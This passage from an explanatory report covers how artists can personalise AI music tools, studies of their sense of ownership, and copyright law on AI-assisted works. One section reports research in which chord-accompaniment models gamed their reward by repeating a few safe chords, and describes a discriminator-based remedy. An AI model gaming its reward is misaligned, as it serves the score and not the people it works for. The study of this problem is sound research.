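where B and A are much smaller tables. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds 1,000,000 numbers. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, the artist trains only 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many.

One base model can have many such additions. *ACE-Step* (2025) trains one for vocals, one for instrument loops and sound effects, and one for rap, which improved the music model's Chinese pronunciation. These cover whole types of music, but an artist could train one on their own catalogue in the same way.

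An artist who trains a LoRA, a small addition to a base model, chooses the LoRA's training data but has no control over what the base model was trained on. The LoRA works only with the base model, so the artist needs continued access to that model.

### Copying the training set, and keeping the model

A model fitted to very few works may reproduce them. *Revealing Subtle Phenotypes in Small Microscopy Datasets Using Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that every fine-tuning method tested tended to memorise the training images when given only ten microscope pictures. An illustrator might well have only ten finished works in a particular style.

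According to *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026), LoRA memorises training images relatively weakly under standard conditions, but does so reliably when the same images appear many times. An illustrator who saves each drawing in five sizes and trains on the whole folder would accidentally make copying more likely. Removing the duplicates before training is an easy precaution.

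A model that copies its training material is less of a problem if only the artist uses it. IRCAM even suggests that a RAVE model fitted too closely to its recordings can be creatively useful. The risk grows when the artist shares the model, because other people may be able to extract near-copies of unreleased work.

Whether artists can keep the model they train depends largely on the tool. RAVE exports a file that the artist can keep and run on their own computer. Neutone Morpho, a commercial alternative, is much easier to train because the musician drags recordings into a window and needs no graphics card. But Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues point out that its models are tied to the company's platform and that sharing them is restricted. Of the ten systems they compared, only RAVE, Morpho and Google's DDSP-VST suited the data, equipment and skills of an individual musician. In the material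 they consulted, some of it from February 2026, they found no practical way for musicians to train Suno or Udio on their own music.

Morpho may be the only realistic choice of the three for a musician with no programming experience, who would need to spend weeks on RAVE. But choosing Morpho means giving up some control over the terms. A file also limits the artist's control, because they can't take it back once they have passed it on.

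### Learning from choices

Sometimes an artist has no example of what they want but recognises it on hearing it. A producer may listen to two bass lines and know at once which one belongs in the track. Preference learning uses choices like this. It often relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each output a score, r, and predicts the choice from the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

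Suppose bass line A has a score of 3 and B has a score of 1. The predicted chance that the producer prefers A is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 88%. The producer picks B, so the software lowers A's score and raises B's. The change is larger when the choice is more surprising. With a step size of 0.5, each score moves by 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44. The new scores are 2.56 and 1.44, and the predicted chance for A falls to 75%.

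In practice, a neural network calculates the scores from the sound, so one choice also changes the scores of similar bass lines that the producer has never heard. This is efficient, but the network may generalize wrongly from the choice. The producer may have wanted a plainer line because this was a verse, and may want the busy one in the chorus. A single score per bass line cannot reflect this difference unless the software also takes the context into account.

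An automatic judge of generated music may not need many ratings to learn from. When the judge in *MuQ-Eval* (2026) was trained on 150 clips, its rankings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.84 when it was trained on the full set of roughly 1,540. The paper likens 150 clips to one artist's discography and concludes that personal judges are practical. That seems a little optimistic, because the experiment tested a smaller training set, not the taste of one artist, who may be less consistent.

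Developers can then train the generator to earn high scores from the judge, a method called reinforcement learning. Modrzejewski and colleagues give the usual goal, which in simplified form is

average score − β × distance from the original model

The second term penalises large departures from what the generator learned before. Another method, direct preference optimisation, uses no judge and trains the generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs.

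### When high scores produce dull music

A generator can learn to earn high scores without making good music. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) studied models that add chords to a melody while someone plays it. Training rewarded the models mainly for chords that fitted the melody, and they learned to repeat a few simple ones. The accompaniment was harmonically correct but monotonous. The usual penalty for moving too far from a reference model did not prevent this.

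This reward measured harmony, not personal taste, so the study does not show that a tool trained on one artist's choices would fail in the same way. It is still a good reason to worry, because a scoring model trained on a few hundred choices has plenty of gaps, and a generator trained against it over thousands of attempts is likely to find some of them.

Reward training has benefits too. In tests of an earlier system, *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords* (2025), listeners preferred the reward-trained model to one that had only learned to imitate existing music. The reward-trained model also adapted well to mistakes in the melody.

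To keep these benefits, Wu, Brade and colleagues added a second network to distinguish the model's chord sequences from real ones. If this network assigns a sequence a probability D of being real, the model receives an extra reward of −log(1 − D). A monotonous sequence with D = 0.1 receives 0.11, while a convincing one with D = 0.9 receives 2.30. The model can no longer do well by repeating safe chords, and it would lose the original reward if it ignored the melody. Twelve expert musicians played with the system, and the researchers report more varied music and a stronger sense of control than with reward training alone.

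For a personal tool, the effect of the remedy depends on which music is treated as real. If that is a general collection of songs, the remedy would probably push an artist who likes strange harmonies back towards ordinary ones. The artist's own recordings would be a better standard, if there were enough of them.

### Changing the connections instead of the model

An artist can also turn the same model into a different instrument without retraining it. *Opening the Design Space* (Martin, 2026) is a first-person account of two years of improvising with five instruments in 15 performances and recordings. Each instrument connected a synthesiser or music software to a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that costs as little as $15. The models on the Raspberry Pi generated control signals rather than sound. The training data were recordings of Martin's own movements on knobs and similar controls, and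 an effective model took less than 30 minutes to train on a normal laptop.

The first model had learned from about an hour of movements on a single control. It produced a number between 0 and 1, which Martin used to set the pitch. An output of 0.6, for example, became 0.6 × 127, or about MIDI note 76. Because the training movements were mostly smooth, the synthesiser kept sliding up and down in odd-sounding runs. Martin decided that such a model would be better at changing the tone. If it controlled a filter setting limited to the range from 40 to 80, an output of 0.6 would become 40 + 0.6 × 40 = 64, and the listener would hear a change in brightness instead of a new note.

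Later instruments made this remapping easier. In one, an iPad ran eight sound generators, and Martin could send the model's signals to any of their settings or swap one generator for another. Martin found that a single trained model was useful in several instruments. He concluded that remapping can replace retraining as a way to discover what a model is good for.

The models were most useful for things a person can't do, such as turning five knobs at once. In one set-up, the model took over 0.1 seconds after Martin stopped playing and handed back control as soon as Martin touched the controls again. Martin describes the result as a device that keeps changing and that the player can guide but not fully control. The model was easier to manage with controllers that had lights showing what it was doing.

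The finding is encouraging for artists who can't do long training runs, and two years of concerts are a tougher test than a short laboratory session. However, Martin was the designer, performer and only judge, and did not directly compare remapping with retraining. Martin also says that updating a model over many sessions still needs systematic study. Remapping is also limited because a model that has learned only smooth movements will keep making them, whatever they control.

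### Old habits and records of taste

The best argument for personal tools that run on the artist's own equipment is that the artist can keep them long enough to learn them, and can change them without asking a company. Sonami and Martin kept their instruments for years, while the musicians in Krol and colleagues' trial lost theirs after two weeks.

The main artistic risk is that a tool trained on an artist's past work will keep leading the artist back to it. One of the musicians in Krol and colleagues' trial valued the variation tool mainly for breaking old habits, and a model that had learned those habits might be less useful for that. Preference learning could narrow an artist's work further, because the artist can choose only from the tool's outputs, and the tool then produces more like the ones chosen. None of these studies measured whether this happens to individual artists over several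 years.

Sonami's and Martin's experience suggests that this is avoidable. Sonami trained on very different sounds to get surprises, and Martin connected old models to new sounds. Both could decide how predictable the instrument should be. A service that adjusts itself after every click without telling the artist doesn't let them make that decision, so it should at least let them turn the personal settings off and hear the original model.

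A record of preferences also reveals more than a finished album, because it includes the versions the artist rejected. A company could use it to make similar choices for other customers. Caramiaux and Donnarumma object to this kind of arrangement, in which companies own the technology and train it further on data from people's use of it. Martin's system also records what the performer plays, but it saves the data to a memory card in the instrument, and the performer decides whether to train on it.

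## Do these controls make artists feel that the work is theirs?

These controls often make artists feel that the work is theirs, at least in the small studies that exist. People are more likely to call a piece their own if they supplied the original idea, made many of the decisions or had to finish it themselves. But good controls don't guarantee this feeling, and the feeling is a poor guide to how much of the piece someone made.

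### How researchers measure ownership

The simplest way to find out is to ask the people who used the tools. In *Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models* (2020), Louie, Coenen and colleagues asked two questions about ownership, each on a scale from 1 to 7. People rated how much they agreed with the statement "I felt the composition created was mine", and then divided the credit between the system and themselves, from 1 (all the system's) to 7 (all their own). The answers can differ, because a songwriter may feel that a song is theirs while admitting that the model wrote most of the notes.

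*Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) distinguishes four feelings. Sense of agency is feeling in control of one's actions and their outcomes. Control is feeling able to direct the creative process. Ownership is feeling that the work is one's own and closely connected to oneself, and authorship is being willing to claim public credit for it. Someone may feel, for example, that a picture reflects their taste without feeling that they produced it.

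They measured all four with a Google DeepMind tool that shows its assumptions before it generates an image, story or video. If a user asks for a cat party, the tool may assume a patio, which the user can remove. The tool also asks multiple-choice questions about anything the prompt left open. Eight colleagues used it for 30 minutes and rated its effect from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change.

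| Feeling | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 4.09 |
| Control | 3.89 |
| Ownership | 3.22 |
| Authorship | 2.75 |

Participants differed widely in how much ownership they felt, so the average rating, which suggests that the tool made little difference, is misleading. Four of the eight gave ownership average ratings between 4 and 5. If all eight count equally, the other four must have averaged between about 1.4 and 2.4. One participant, who had picked from the tool's options at every step, "definitely felt no ownership" of the result and was no longer sure it was what they had wanted. Yet all eight said that the tool's questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools did.

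Five of the eight participants worked in AI research and engineering, and they compared the tool with others from memory. The study is therefore weak evidence about artists in general. It does show that people can feel in control of a process without feeling that they own the result.

The Creativity Support Index, which Mirowski and colleagues used with comedians, also covers exploration, immersion and collaboration, but not ownership. Louie, Engel and Huang (2021), in *Expressive Communication*, point out that it relies on what users say about themselves, so it cannot show whether a tool improved the work. Other methods have gaps too:

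| Method | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scales | How strongly people feel something just after a session | Their reasons, and disagreements that disappear in the average |
| Interviews | Reasons, doubts and exceptions | How common a view is, and criticism that people are too polite to give the tool's makers |
| Logs of edits | What people changed, and when | What they felt, and any work they did in other software |
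| Use over several weeks | Whether the tool suits real work once the novelty has worn off | How they would have felt with a different tool, unless the study includes one |

### Steering tools against a plain generator

Two experiments from 2020 and 2021 tested whether people feel more ownership of the work when they have more controls. The models are now old, but the comparisons are still useful because each participant used both a simpler and a more controllable interface.

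In the 2020 experiment, 21 people who had played an instrument but had little or no experience of composing each wrote two short pieces to match a picture, with 15 minutes for each piece. Both interfaces used Coconet, a model trained on Bach chorales that fills the gaps in two bars of four-part music. In the plain interface, users could write notes, have the model add the rest, and erase and regenerate any section. The other, Cococo, also let them choose which of the four voices to generate, pick from several versions, and move sliders towards "happy" or "sad", "conventional" or "surprising", and "similar" or "different".

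| Rating out of 7 | Plain interface | Cococo |
|---|---|---|
| The system was controllable | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| The composition was mine | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Credit due to me | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Effort (difference not significant) | 4.8 | 4.1 |

People who composed with Cococo rated their share of the credit only slightly above 4, the middle of the scale, but felt fairly strongly that the piece was theirs. Many had built their piece one voice at a time, which let them hear and judge each part before adding another. One participant said that with the plain interface the "machine is doing all the work", and felt "more useful as a composer" with Cococo.

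However, the sliders gave weaker control than that 5.9 might suggest. Like Lyria RealTime's settings, they changed the odds without ruling any note out:

chance of a note ∝ model's probability × slider's weight

In a simplified, invented example, a voice can sing either E flat, which makes a C chord sound sad, or E natural, which makes it sound happy. The model gives E flat a 75% chance and E natural 25%. Moving the slider to "happy" triples the weight of E natural from 0.25 to 0.75, which only matches the weight of E flat, so the sad note still comes up half the time. Some participants moved the "surprising" slider to get shorter, busier notes, which it did not reliably produce.

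In the 2021 experiment, 26 people from various occupations made 15-second piano phrases to match a picture. With the "Radio" interface, they requested ten random phrases at a time and picked one. With the "Steering" interface, they chose three five-second chunks one by one and could ask for options that were, for example, higher, slower or more dissonant. Average ratings for ownership were 2.42 with Radio and 4.8 with Steering, and those for control were 2.58 and 5.0.

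Nobody in the Steering condition wrote or edited a note. The researchers had generated all the chunks beforehand, with 100 options at each of the three stages, giving 1,000,000 possible phrases. People's sense of ownership roughly doubled because they chose three times, with some filters, when they had previously chosen once. One participant said of a Radio phrase, "I don't feel it was mine", because picking an example had shown so little of their preference.

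Louie and colleagues also kept the Radio interface and replaced a weak model with a better one. That raised ownership from 2.28 to 2.84, a gain of 0.56 points, compared with a gain of 2.38 points from the better interface. A company that wants its users to feel their songs are their own may therefore gain more from giving them more decisions to make than from improving the sound, although the gap between those two models may not be typical.

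Composers' greater sense of ownership was not just satisfaction with a better piece, since they did not rate their Steering phrases significantly higher for expressing the picture. Twenty listeners who had not composed anything made 1,020 comparisons and did prefer the Steering phrases, but only by 0.31 on a scale from −2 to 2. Steering helped when the picture showed fear or conflict, which the model seldom produced by chance, but not when it showed sadness or curiosity.

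### Four weeks with a variation tool

Beginners who compose for ten or fifteen minutes may respond differently from musicians with a style and a reputation to protect. Krol, Llano and McCormack (2025), in *Supporting Creative Ownership through Deep Learning-Based Music Variation*, studied eight practising musicians, from a guitar-playing hobbyist to a composer and educator. The musicians spent four weeks writing a song with an improved version of the variation tool that other musicians had helped to design. They kept journals, the software logged their use, and the researchers interviewed them at the end.

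One participant said the tool "is only as good as you are". It cannot start a piece without a phrase from the musician. Many of its variations were partly chaotic, and participants rarely liked a whole one. They kept what the researchers call "moments", such as a few notes that suggested where the piece could go, and developed these themselves.

The musicians generally felt in control of the process, and one called themselves "the only one in control". They disagreed more about whether the finished song was theirs. One claimed complete ownership because everything had grown from a motif they had composed. Another described the song as collaborative and gave the tool 10% of the credit, because it had worked from the musician's material and most of the emotion came from the musician. A third said the song would not exist without both the musician and the tool, but still felt it was mostly theirs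 because they had done the work.

This third musician told the researchers that they did not want variations that were closer to finished, because the song would then feel less like their own. Krol and colleagues conclude that tools for musicians who care about ownership should require effort. This is plausible, but in the 2020 experiment people felt more ownership with Cococo even though they did not report working harder, which suggests that the amount of effort is not what matters. Both tools required people to make more musical decisions, and those may matter more than hard work.

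The trial didn't compare the tool with any other, and composers who start from their own melody might feel that they own the song whatever software they use. The researchers also recruited through their lab's contacts and were studying their own tool, so participants may have been kind about it. Still, four weeks of work on a real song is much better evidence about practising musicians than a 15-minute exercise, and the disagreement about credit suggests that people were answering honestly.

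The musicians also recognised that the tool would be less useful to a beginner, who could not turn a good half-bar into a song. A design that protects skilled musicians' ownership may therefore leave novices with little work of their own.

### More like a guide than a director

Live steering gives the player constant but not necessarily precise control. In the user study in *Live Music Models*, five music enthusiasts explored MusicFX DJ for about 20 minutes while thinking aloud, and were then interviewed. Three compared it to playing with other people or to building up loops in music software. One started with an acoustic guitar that suggested a walk in a forest after rain, then added a flute for birdsong, and a harp.

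Players felt that they could steer the music only broadly, and the Lyria Team concludes that they felt "more like a guide than a director". One said the model was "meeting you half way", and another compared it to throwing ingredients into a pot for the AI to cook. The second participant had a good amount of control when setting up a sound but much less when refining it. Sometimes a melody they liked disappeared, and they had no way to bring it back.

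Control also became less predictable as players added prompts. The way the system blends prompts probably explains part of this. If a player adds a third prompt at the same slider setting as the first two, each of the first two drops from a half to a third of the blend, even though their sliders haven't moved. One participant complained that a new prompt could suddenly "take over the track".

The interviewers asked about control and the partnership with the AI, but their list of questions includes none about ownership. They had also told participants to treat the tool as an "interactive radio", which is not how most people think about something they have made. With five participants and half an hour each, the study identifies useful complaints for designers to address, but it cannot show whether anyone would call the music theirs.

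### Judging the controls without measuring the feeling

MusGU+, the comparison of ten music generators by Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues, is meant to help musicians choose a tool, since they can't wait for a four-week trial of each one. It scores each system 0, 0.5 or 1 on 15 criteria, four of which concern control: what kinds of input the system accepts, whether the user can vary the controls over time, whether one feature can change without disturbing the others, and what settings are available. A system that scored 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 on these four would get 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%, and would still appear if a musician filtered for at least 60% on controllability.

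These scores show that a control exists, not how well it works or how it feels to use. The researchers say that controllability in particular needs testing with musicians, and they leave out artistic value and creative support. Still, RAVE is among the four systems they rate highest for control, and it often works from sound the musician supplies. It therefore has one of the features the musicians in the four-week trial connected with ownership, though nobody has tested whether it has the same effect.

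In *Workflow-Based Evaluation of Music Generation Systems* (Dadman, Bremdal and Bergsland, 2025), a single evaluator used eight open-source systems to compose, arrange and design sounds in February and March 2024. The evaluator scored them from 1 to 5 on music production criteria. The systems worked best as additions to a producer's skills. They did not reliably sustain a theme or structure, so the producer had to provide it.

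That suggests producers were still doing important parts of the work, but not that they felt they owned the result. Later models may have taken over some of the structural work. Dadman and colleagues describe the study as preliminary, and it had only one evaluator, so it can't measure how much producers would disagree. They give a good reason to prefer open-source tools, which is that a company can change an online service without its users knowing.

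### What adoption figures leave out

Moises' *Professional Musicians Lead AI Adoption* (2026) reports that 78% of professional musicians had used AI for music-related work in the past year, compared with 60% of hobbyists. The company, which sells AI music tools, surveyed 1,525 musicians with the research firm Water & Music in late 2025. Among those who earned money from music, 26% said AI had increased their earnings and fewer than 4% said it had reduced them.

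These figures come from a vendor, Moises, and about 80% of the respondents were its users. People who use an AI music app are more likely than other musicians to use AI and to recommend it, as 92% of the AI users said they would, so the survey can't support a claim about musicians in general. The comparison between professionals and hobbyists is a little more reliable because both groups include Moises users, but Moises may attract different kinds of professional and hobbyist.

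The Moises announcement includes no figures on ownership, though the company presents the results as evidence that musicians are improving their skills and not outsourcing their creativity. Much of the use it describes leaves little doubt about who made the music. The most common benefit, reported by 40%, was learning more songs. A guitarist who uses AI to remove the guitar from a recording and practise along has no reason to feel less like a musician. Musicians can therefore adopt AI tools widely and still object strongly to software that writes the song.

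### When convenience weakens ownership

People can be unsure what they contributed when an AI tool generates most of a work. *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2025) studied a ten-week university course in which students, most of them new to music production, worked in teams. Each team used AI tools to make three songs and released them on Spotify. The researchers reviewed the coursework and interviewed nine of the 20 students.

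The students liked the speed, and one said they would never have made a song without AI. But in some groups, AI's first output shaped much of what followed, "70 or 80%" of the song by one student's estimate. Another student found it hard to include AI audio without it taking over, "like 95% AI and 5% us". One team gave up some convenience to protect its sense of ownership. It chose several weaker tools because it feared that a single powerful one would "verge on making its own song".

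Many of the students described the finished songs as their own achievements, even where AI had played a decisive part. Fu and colleagues call this inflated self-assessment and suspect that the students knew too little about music to judge the results. That seems a bit harsh, since the students had rejected a lot of material and spent hours fitting the rest together. One spent four or five hours just editing chords. The study also has no separate measure of how much each person and each tool contributed, so it is hard to say how far the students' pride exceeded their part in the songs.

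Automated help may reduce artists' sense of ownership, especially if they are experienced. Wang and Pushkarna cite a 2026 study by W. He that found this effect in AI-assisted music-making. A composer in the four-week trial said that AI systems with more creative freedom took away "my sense of worth". The composer did not feel that way about the variation tool, because they were still shaping the music themselves.

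Small changes can matter if they affect something the artist chose carefully. *MultiVerse* (2026) studied artists' reactions to software that adapts a song's lyrics to the listener. One songwriter said that changing "just one word feels like it's a little off", and larger changes often weakened the artists' sense of authorship. They also disagreed about who owned the adapted lyrics. An AI engineer who already used AI in creative work claimed full ownership, while others wanted to share it with the listener, the algorithm, its developer or the company.

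A sense of ownership depends partly on beliefs that people bring with them, so better controls can't always create it. One of Wang and Pushkarna's participants felt no ownership of any AI output. A company's logo had once appeared in a generated image, and it was "a constant reminder of the training data from real creatives". The problem was the terms on which the model was trained, which better controls would not have changed.

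### Giving up control on purpose

Pons, Zukowski and colleagues (2025), in *Music and Artificial Intelligence*, catalogued 337 musical works made with AI and released by July 2025, including singles, albums, live performances and installations. Only a few of the singles and albums relied on a model to generate whole songs. Most used AI for particular tasks, such as writing a bass line, designing a sound or suggesting lyrics. The researchers, who work at Stability AI, suggest that artists prefer this approach because it preserves their creative agency.

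The explanation is reasonable, but the survey cannot confirm it, because Pons and colleagues classified the works and inferred the motives. They also excluded casual creators, who mostly use services that generate whole songs, so the low share of such songs partly reflects whom they chose to study.

Some artists give up control deliberately. In 2019 the group Dadabots began *Relentless Doppelganger*, a continuous stream of death metal generated by a model that takes no prompts. Forest Little Music made *The Laziness Complex* in 2024 and described it as having "lazy artwork, lazy sound, lazy production". In works like these, the artist decides on the idea and then leaves the notes to the model. If these artists rated how much control they had over the music, they would score low, even though they did exactly what they intended.

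Holly Herndon, Grimes and Sevdaliza instead released AI models of their own voices so that the public could make songs with them. They gave up much of their control over the output but kept some say over the terms by asking for around half the royalties. Artists can therefore willingly give up one kind of control while insisting on another, and a study that measures only how someone feels about a finished track will miss this.

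### Tools designed with artists and without them

These studies show that some controls increase the feeling of ownership, but not that artists need to help design those controls. None of the studies compares a tool designed with artists against a similar tool designed without them.

The 2020 experiment comes closest to testing whether involving artists in a tool's design increases users' sense of ownership. Before building Cococo, the researchers interviewed 11 novice composers, and several struggled when the model filled in all the voices at once. One asked whether it could "just harmonize one". Cococo let users choose which voices to fill in, and participants in the later experiment used this control to build their pieces step by step. But Cococo also had more controls than the plain interface, and people might have felt just as much ownership if the engineers had thought of those controls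 without consulting composers.

In a fair test, two teams would get the same model, budget and time, but only one would work with artists. Other artists would then use both tools for several weeks without knowing which was which. This would be expensive, and it would take more than one pair of teams, because one team might have better designers. Krol and colleagues plan a different comparison. Experts would judge whether composers write better music with the variation tool than with more automated systems. That would test whether relying more on the musician improves the music, regardless of who designed the tool.

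The best argument so far that designing tools with artists affects whether they feel the work is theirs comes from how the variation tool was developed. After hearing from musicians in the first workshop, the researchers built a tool that needs a musician's phrase to begin. Participants in the four-week trial gave this feature most often as the reason the music was theirs. But the researchers also drew on an earlier software project called MidiFormers, so they might have built something similar without the workshops.

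## How much human control does copyright law require of an author?

In the United States, copyright covers only the parts of a work whose content a person decided. No rule sets a minimum number of edits or prompts. The U.S. Copyright Office, which registers works, does not think prompts alone are enough, as it explains in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025). An artist has challenged that view in a Colorado court.

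Artists may feel that a work is theirs and still have no copyright in it. In Louie and colleagues' 2021 experiment, making a piano phrase by choosing three ready-made chunks gave people some sense that it was their own. But the Copyright Office generally refuses to register a selection of only two or three items, so copyright probably would not cover these phrases.

### Why this matters for the design of tools

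An artist can sell a song that has no copyright, but can't stop anyone else from copying it. A tool's controls therefore affect what the artist can protect from copying. A text box accepts only instructions, while a tool that takes a hummed melody or a drawing lets artists put something of their own into the result. Convenient features can weaken a copyright claim. ChatGPT, for example, expanded users' requests before passing them to the image model DALL·E 3, and the Copyright Office regards such rewriting as further evidence that the user does not control the output.

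Records of how a work was made can also help an artist register it. Copyright begins when someone creates a work, but American owners generally have to apply for registration before they can sue over copying. If a work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, the applicant must disclose it and briefly describe the human contribution. A tool that saved the artist's original melody, each generated version and every later edit would make this much easier. The log could show that the melody came first, but it would not make prompting count as authorship, even if it recorded hundreds of prompts.

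### Instructions and expression

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea and leaves the idea free for others to use. The US Supreme Court has described the author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". The expression needs only a little creativity, and hard work does not make up for a lack of it.

A person can use a machine and still be an author. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photographic portrait because the photographer had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light. A person who hires someone else to do the work can sometimes be the author too. One court accepted that a man who had assembled a set of maps could be the author of the combined version, because the printer had only carried out his detailed directions. Another court rejected a claim from someone who had told programmers what a piece of software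 should do but had written none of it.

The Copyright Office thinks writing a prompt is more like telling programmers what a program should do than directing a printer's work. To illustrate, it asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt also specified the weather, the lighting and "highly detailed wood". The image included the glasses and the pipe but not the wood. Gemini filled in the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and gave it a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

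Some image generators let users fix the random starting point, called a seed, so that the same prompt gives nearly the same image each time. This probably would not change the legal result, because the Office considers how much the person controls the outcome, not whether they can predict it. A user could reproduce the cat exactly without having decided what it looks like.

The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the US Copyright Office that a person who writes a sufficiently detailed prompt should count as the author of the output if it reflects that person's original conception. The Office accepts that this could happen one day, but concluded that the systems available in January 2025 did not give users enough control.

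### Adding, arranging and editing

Artists have a stronger claim to copyright when they give the model something they made. Kris Kashtanova drew a face with roses growing from it, then had a model turn the drawing into a realistic picture called *Rose Enigma*. The Copyright Office registered it in 2023, but only for the drawing that viewers could still recognise in the result. Kashtanova had no claim to the realistic lips, the three-dimensional roses or the lighting.

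When an artist gives a model their own work, that work has to remain recognisable in the output for copyright to protect it. The applicant for *Suryast* gave a model a photograph and asked for the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The US Copyright Office refused to register the result because the photograph was not clearly recognisable in it. Krol and colleagues' variation tool should give musicians a fairly strong claim because it starts from their own phrase, but a chaotic variation might not keep enough of that phrase to protect.

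Selecting and arranging generated material can also count as authorship. Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* combined Kashtanova's own text with images from the generator Midjourney. The US Copyright Office registered the whole book, then learned how the images had been made and replaced the registration with a narrower one in 2023. The new registration covers the text and the way Kashtanova selected and arranged the images and words, but not the images themselves, even though Kashtanova had used hundreds or thousands of prompts. Someone could therefore probably reuse a single picture from the book but not copy its pages.

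Later edits are the least settled category. If an artist repaints part of a generated picture, copyright can cover the repainting. Midjourney's region tool is a harder case because the model fills the chosen area from a new prompt. The US Copyright Office says such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let users control where individual elements go, and that the result may qualify if the changes are creative enough. It decides this case by case, which is reasonable for a registration office but gives artists little idea of how much editing is enough.

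Artists can still use AI as an aid. A film with generated backgrounds can have copyright as a whole, and so can a song whose writer used a model only to brainstorm. By January 2026, the Copyright Office had registered thousands of works made with AI.

### Thaler v. Perlmutter

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied in 2019 to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by his program, the Creativity Machine. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, he named the program as the sole author and himself only as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and Thaler sued.

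A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in 2025, reasoning that many parts of the Copyright Act make sense only if authors are human. For instance, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026 and gave no reason (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The appeals ruling stands, but the Supreme Court has not addressed the question itself, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026).

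The case is of limited help to artists. Thaler said the machine had worked on its own, so the courts did not have to decide how much a person must contribute.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen's case raises that question. In 2022 he used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at a state fair. The facts here come from the government's side, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney produced four images each time. He eventually accepted one, corrected details in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

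The Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own edits if he gave up any claim to the underlying Midjourney image. He declined and sued in 2024. He also refused to disclose the prompts, saying it would be like explaining a magic trick. The Office therefore could not compare the final prompt with the picture, and Allen lost a chance to show how closely they matched.

Allen compares using Midjourney to using a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, and argues that luck has never prevented artists from owning their work. The Copyright Office replies that a photographer can control the pose, the background and the light, while Allen could only accept or reject whole images. It found no sign that the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th. It also cites another user's request for a happy white bunny with low ears, for which Midjourney returned four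 quite different bunnies, several with high ears and one missing an ear.

The bunny is good evidence that Midjourney did not follow prompts closely at the time. It is weaker evidence about Allen's picture, because only his side has seen the prompts. However, Allen said they covered things such as the tone, colours, composition and style, and he did not claim to have specified the number of people, their dresses or the position of the lights.

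The case was still pending in May 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). The list of filings in the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* still showed no ruling at the end of August.

A ruling may also settle less than artists hope. Judges interpret the Copyright Act for themselves, but they defer considerably to an agency when it applies the law to particular facts. If the Office wins, the court may have found only that its refusal was reasonable. The Office argues that even if Allen wins, the court can tell it to reconsider the application but can't order it to register the picture.

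### One song made three ways

Suppose a songwriter asks a model for "a slow folk song about leaving home, with a female voice and acoustic guitar". The model writes the words and music and generates the recording. The table applies the Copyright Office's reasoning to that song and to two versions in which the songwriter does more.

| Version | What the songwriter contributes | What US copyright would probably cover | What others could still copy |
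|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | The request | Nothing in the song | The whole song |
| Own melody | The same request and a 16-bar melody they wrote | The melody, where listeners can still recognise it | The model's words and guitar part |
| Regenerated and rearranged | Cuts the first version into 12 sections, drops three, reorders the other nine and regenerates four of them | The selection and order, if creative enough | Any single section |

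In the single-prompt version, the songwriter supplied a subject, a mood and some instruments, which are all ideas, and the model determined every word and note.

The version with the songwriter's melody resembles *Rose Enigma*. The songwriter owns the melody once they write it down or record it, and keeps it after giving it to a model. But some controls, such as MusicGen's melody input, preserve a melody only roughly. If listeners could no longer recognise the melody, the claim to the generated song would look more like the failed claim for *Suryast*.

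The rearranged version resembles the comic book, with nine sections of music in place of the images. The four regenerated sections are doubtful because the songwriter decided where new music should go, but the model generated it. The songwriter's copyright claim would be safer if they also gave the model a melody or lyrics for those sections.

The same reasoning applies to the songwriter in the earlier example who kept an unexpected cello tune. They could probably claim the melody they hummed and the line of lyrics they wrote, but probably not the cello tune, however much it improved the song.

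### The United Kingdom and China

British law might protect even a song generated from a single prompt. A 1988 statute protects computer-generated works that have no human author for 50 years from the year they are made. It treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author, which could mean the songwriter who typed the prompt or the company that built and ran the model. No court had applied the rule to AI when the government reviewed it in 2022. The government kept the rule after that review but opened another consultation on it in December 2024. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office described the rule as still in force.

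This approach avoids arguments about how many edits are enough, but it may not favour artists. If the company made the necessary arrangements, it could own the copyright in a song that an artist directed.

Like the American courts, the Beijing Internet Court started from the principle that an author must be human, but in 2023 it accepted a man as the author of an image he had made with the open model Stable Diffusion. The court considered his choice of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments an intellectual achievement that reflected his personal expression. By contrast, the US Copyright Office did not accept Allen's 624 attempts as evidence that he controlled the picture.

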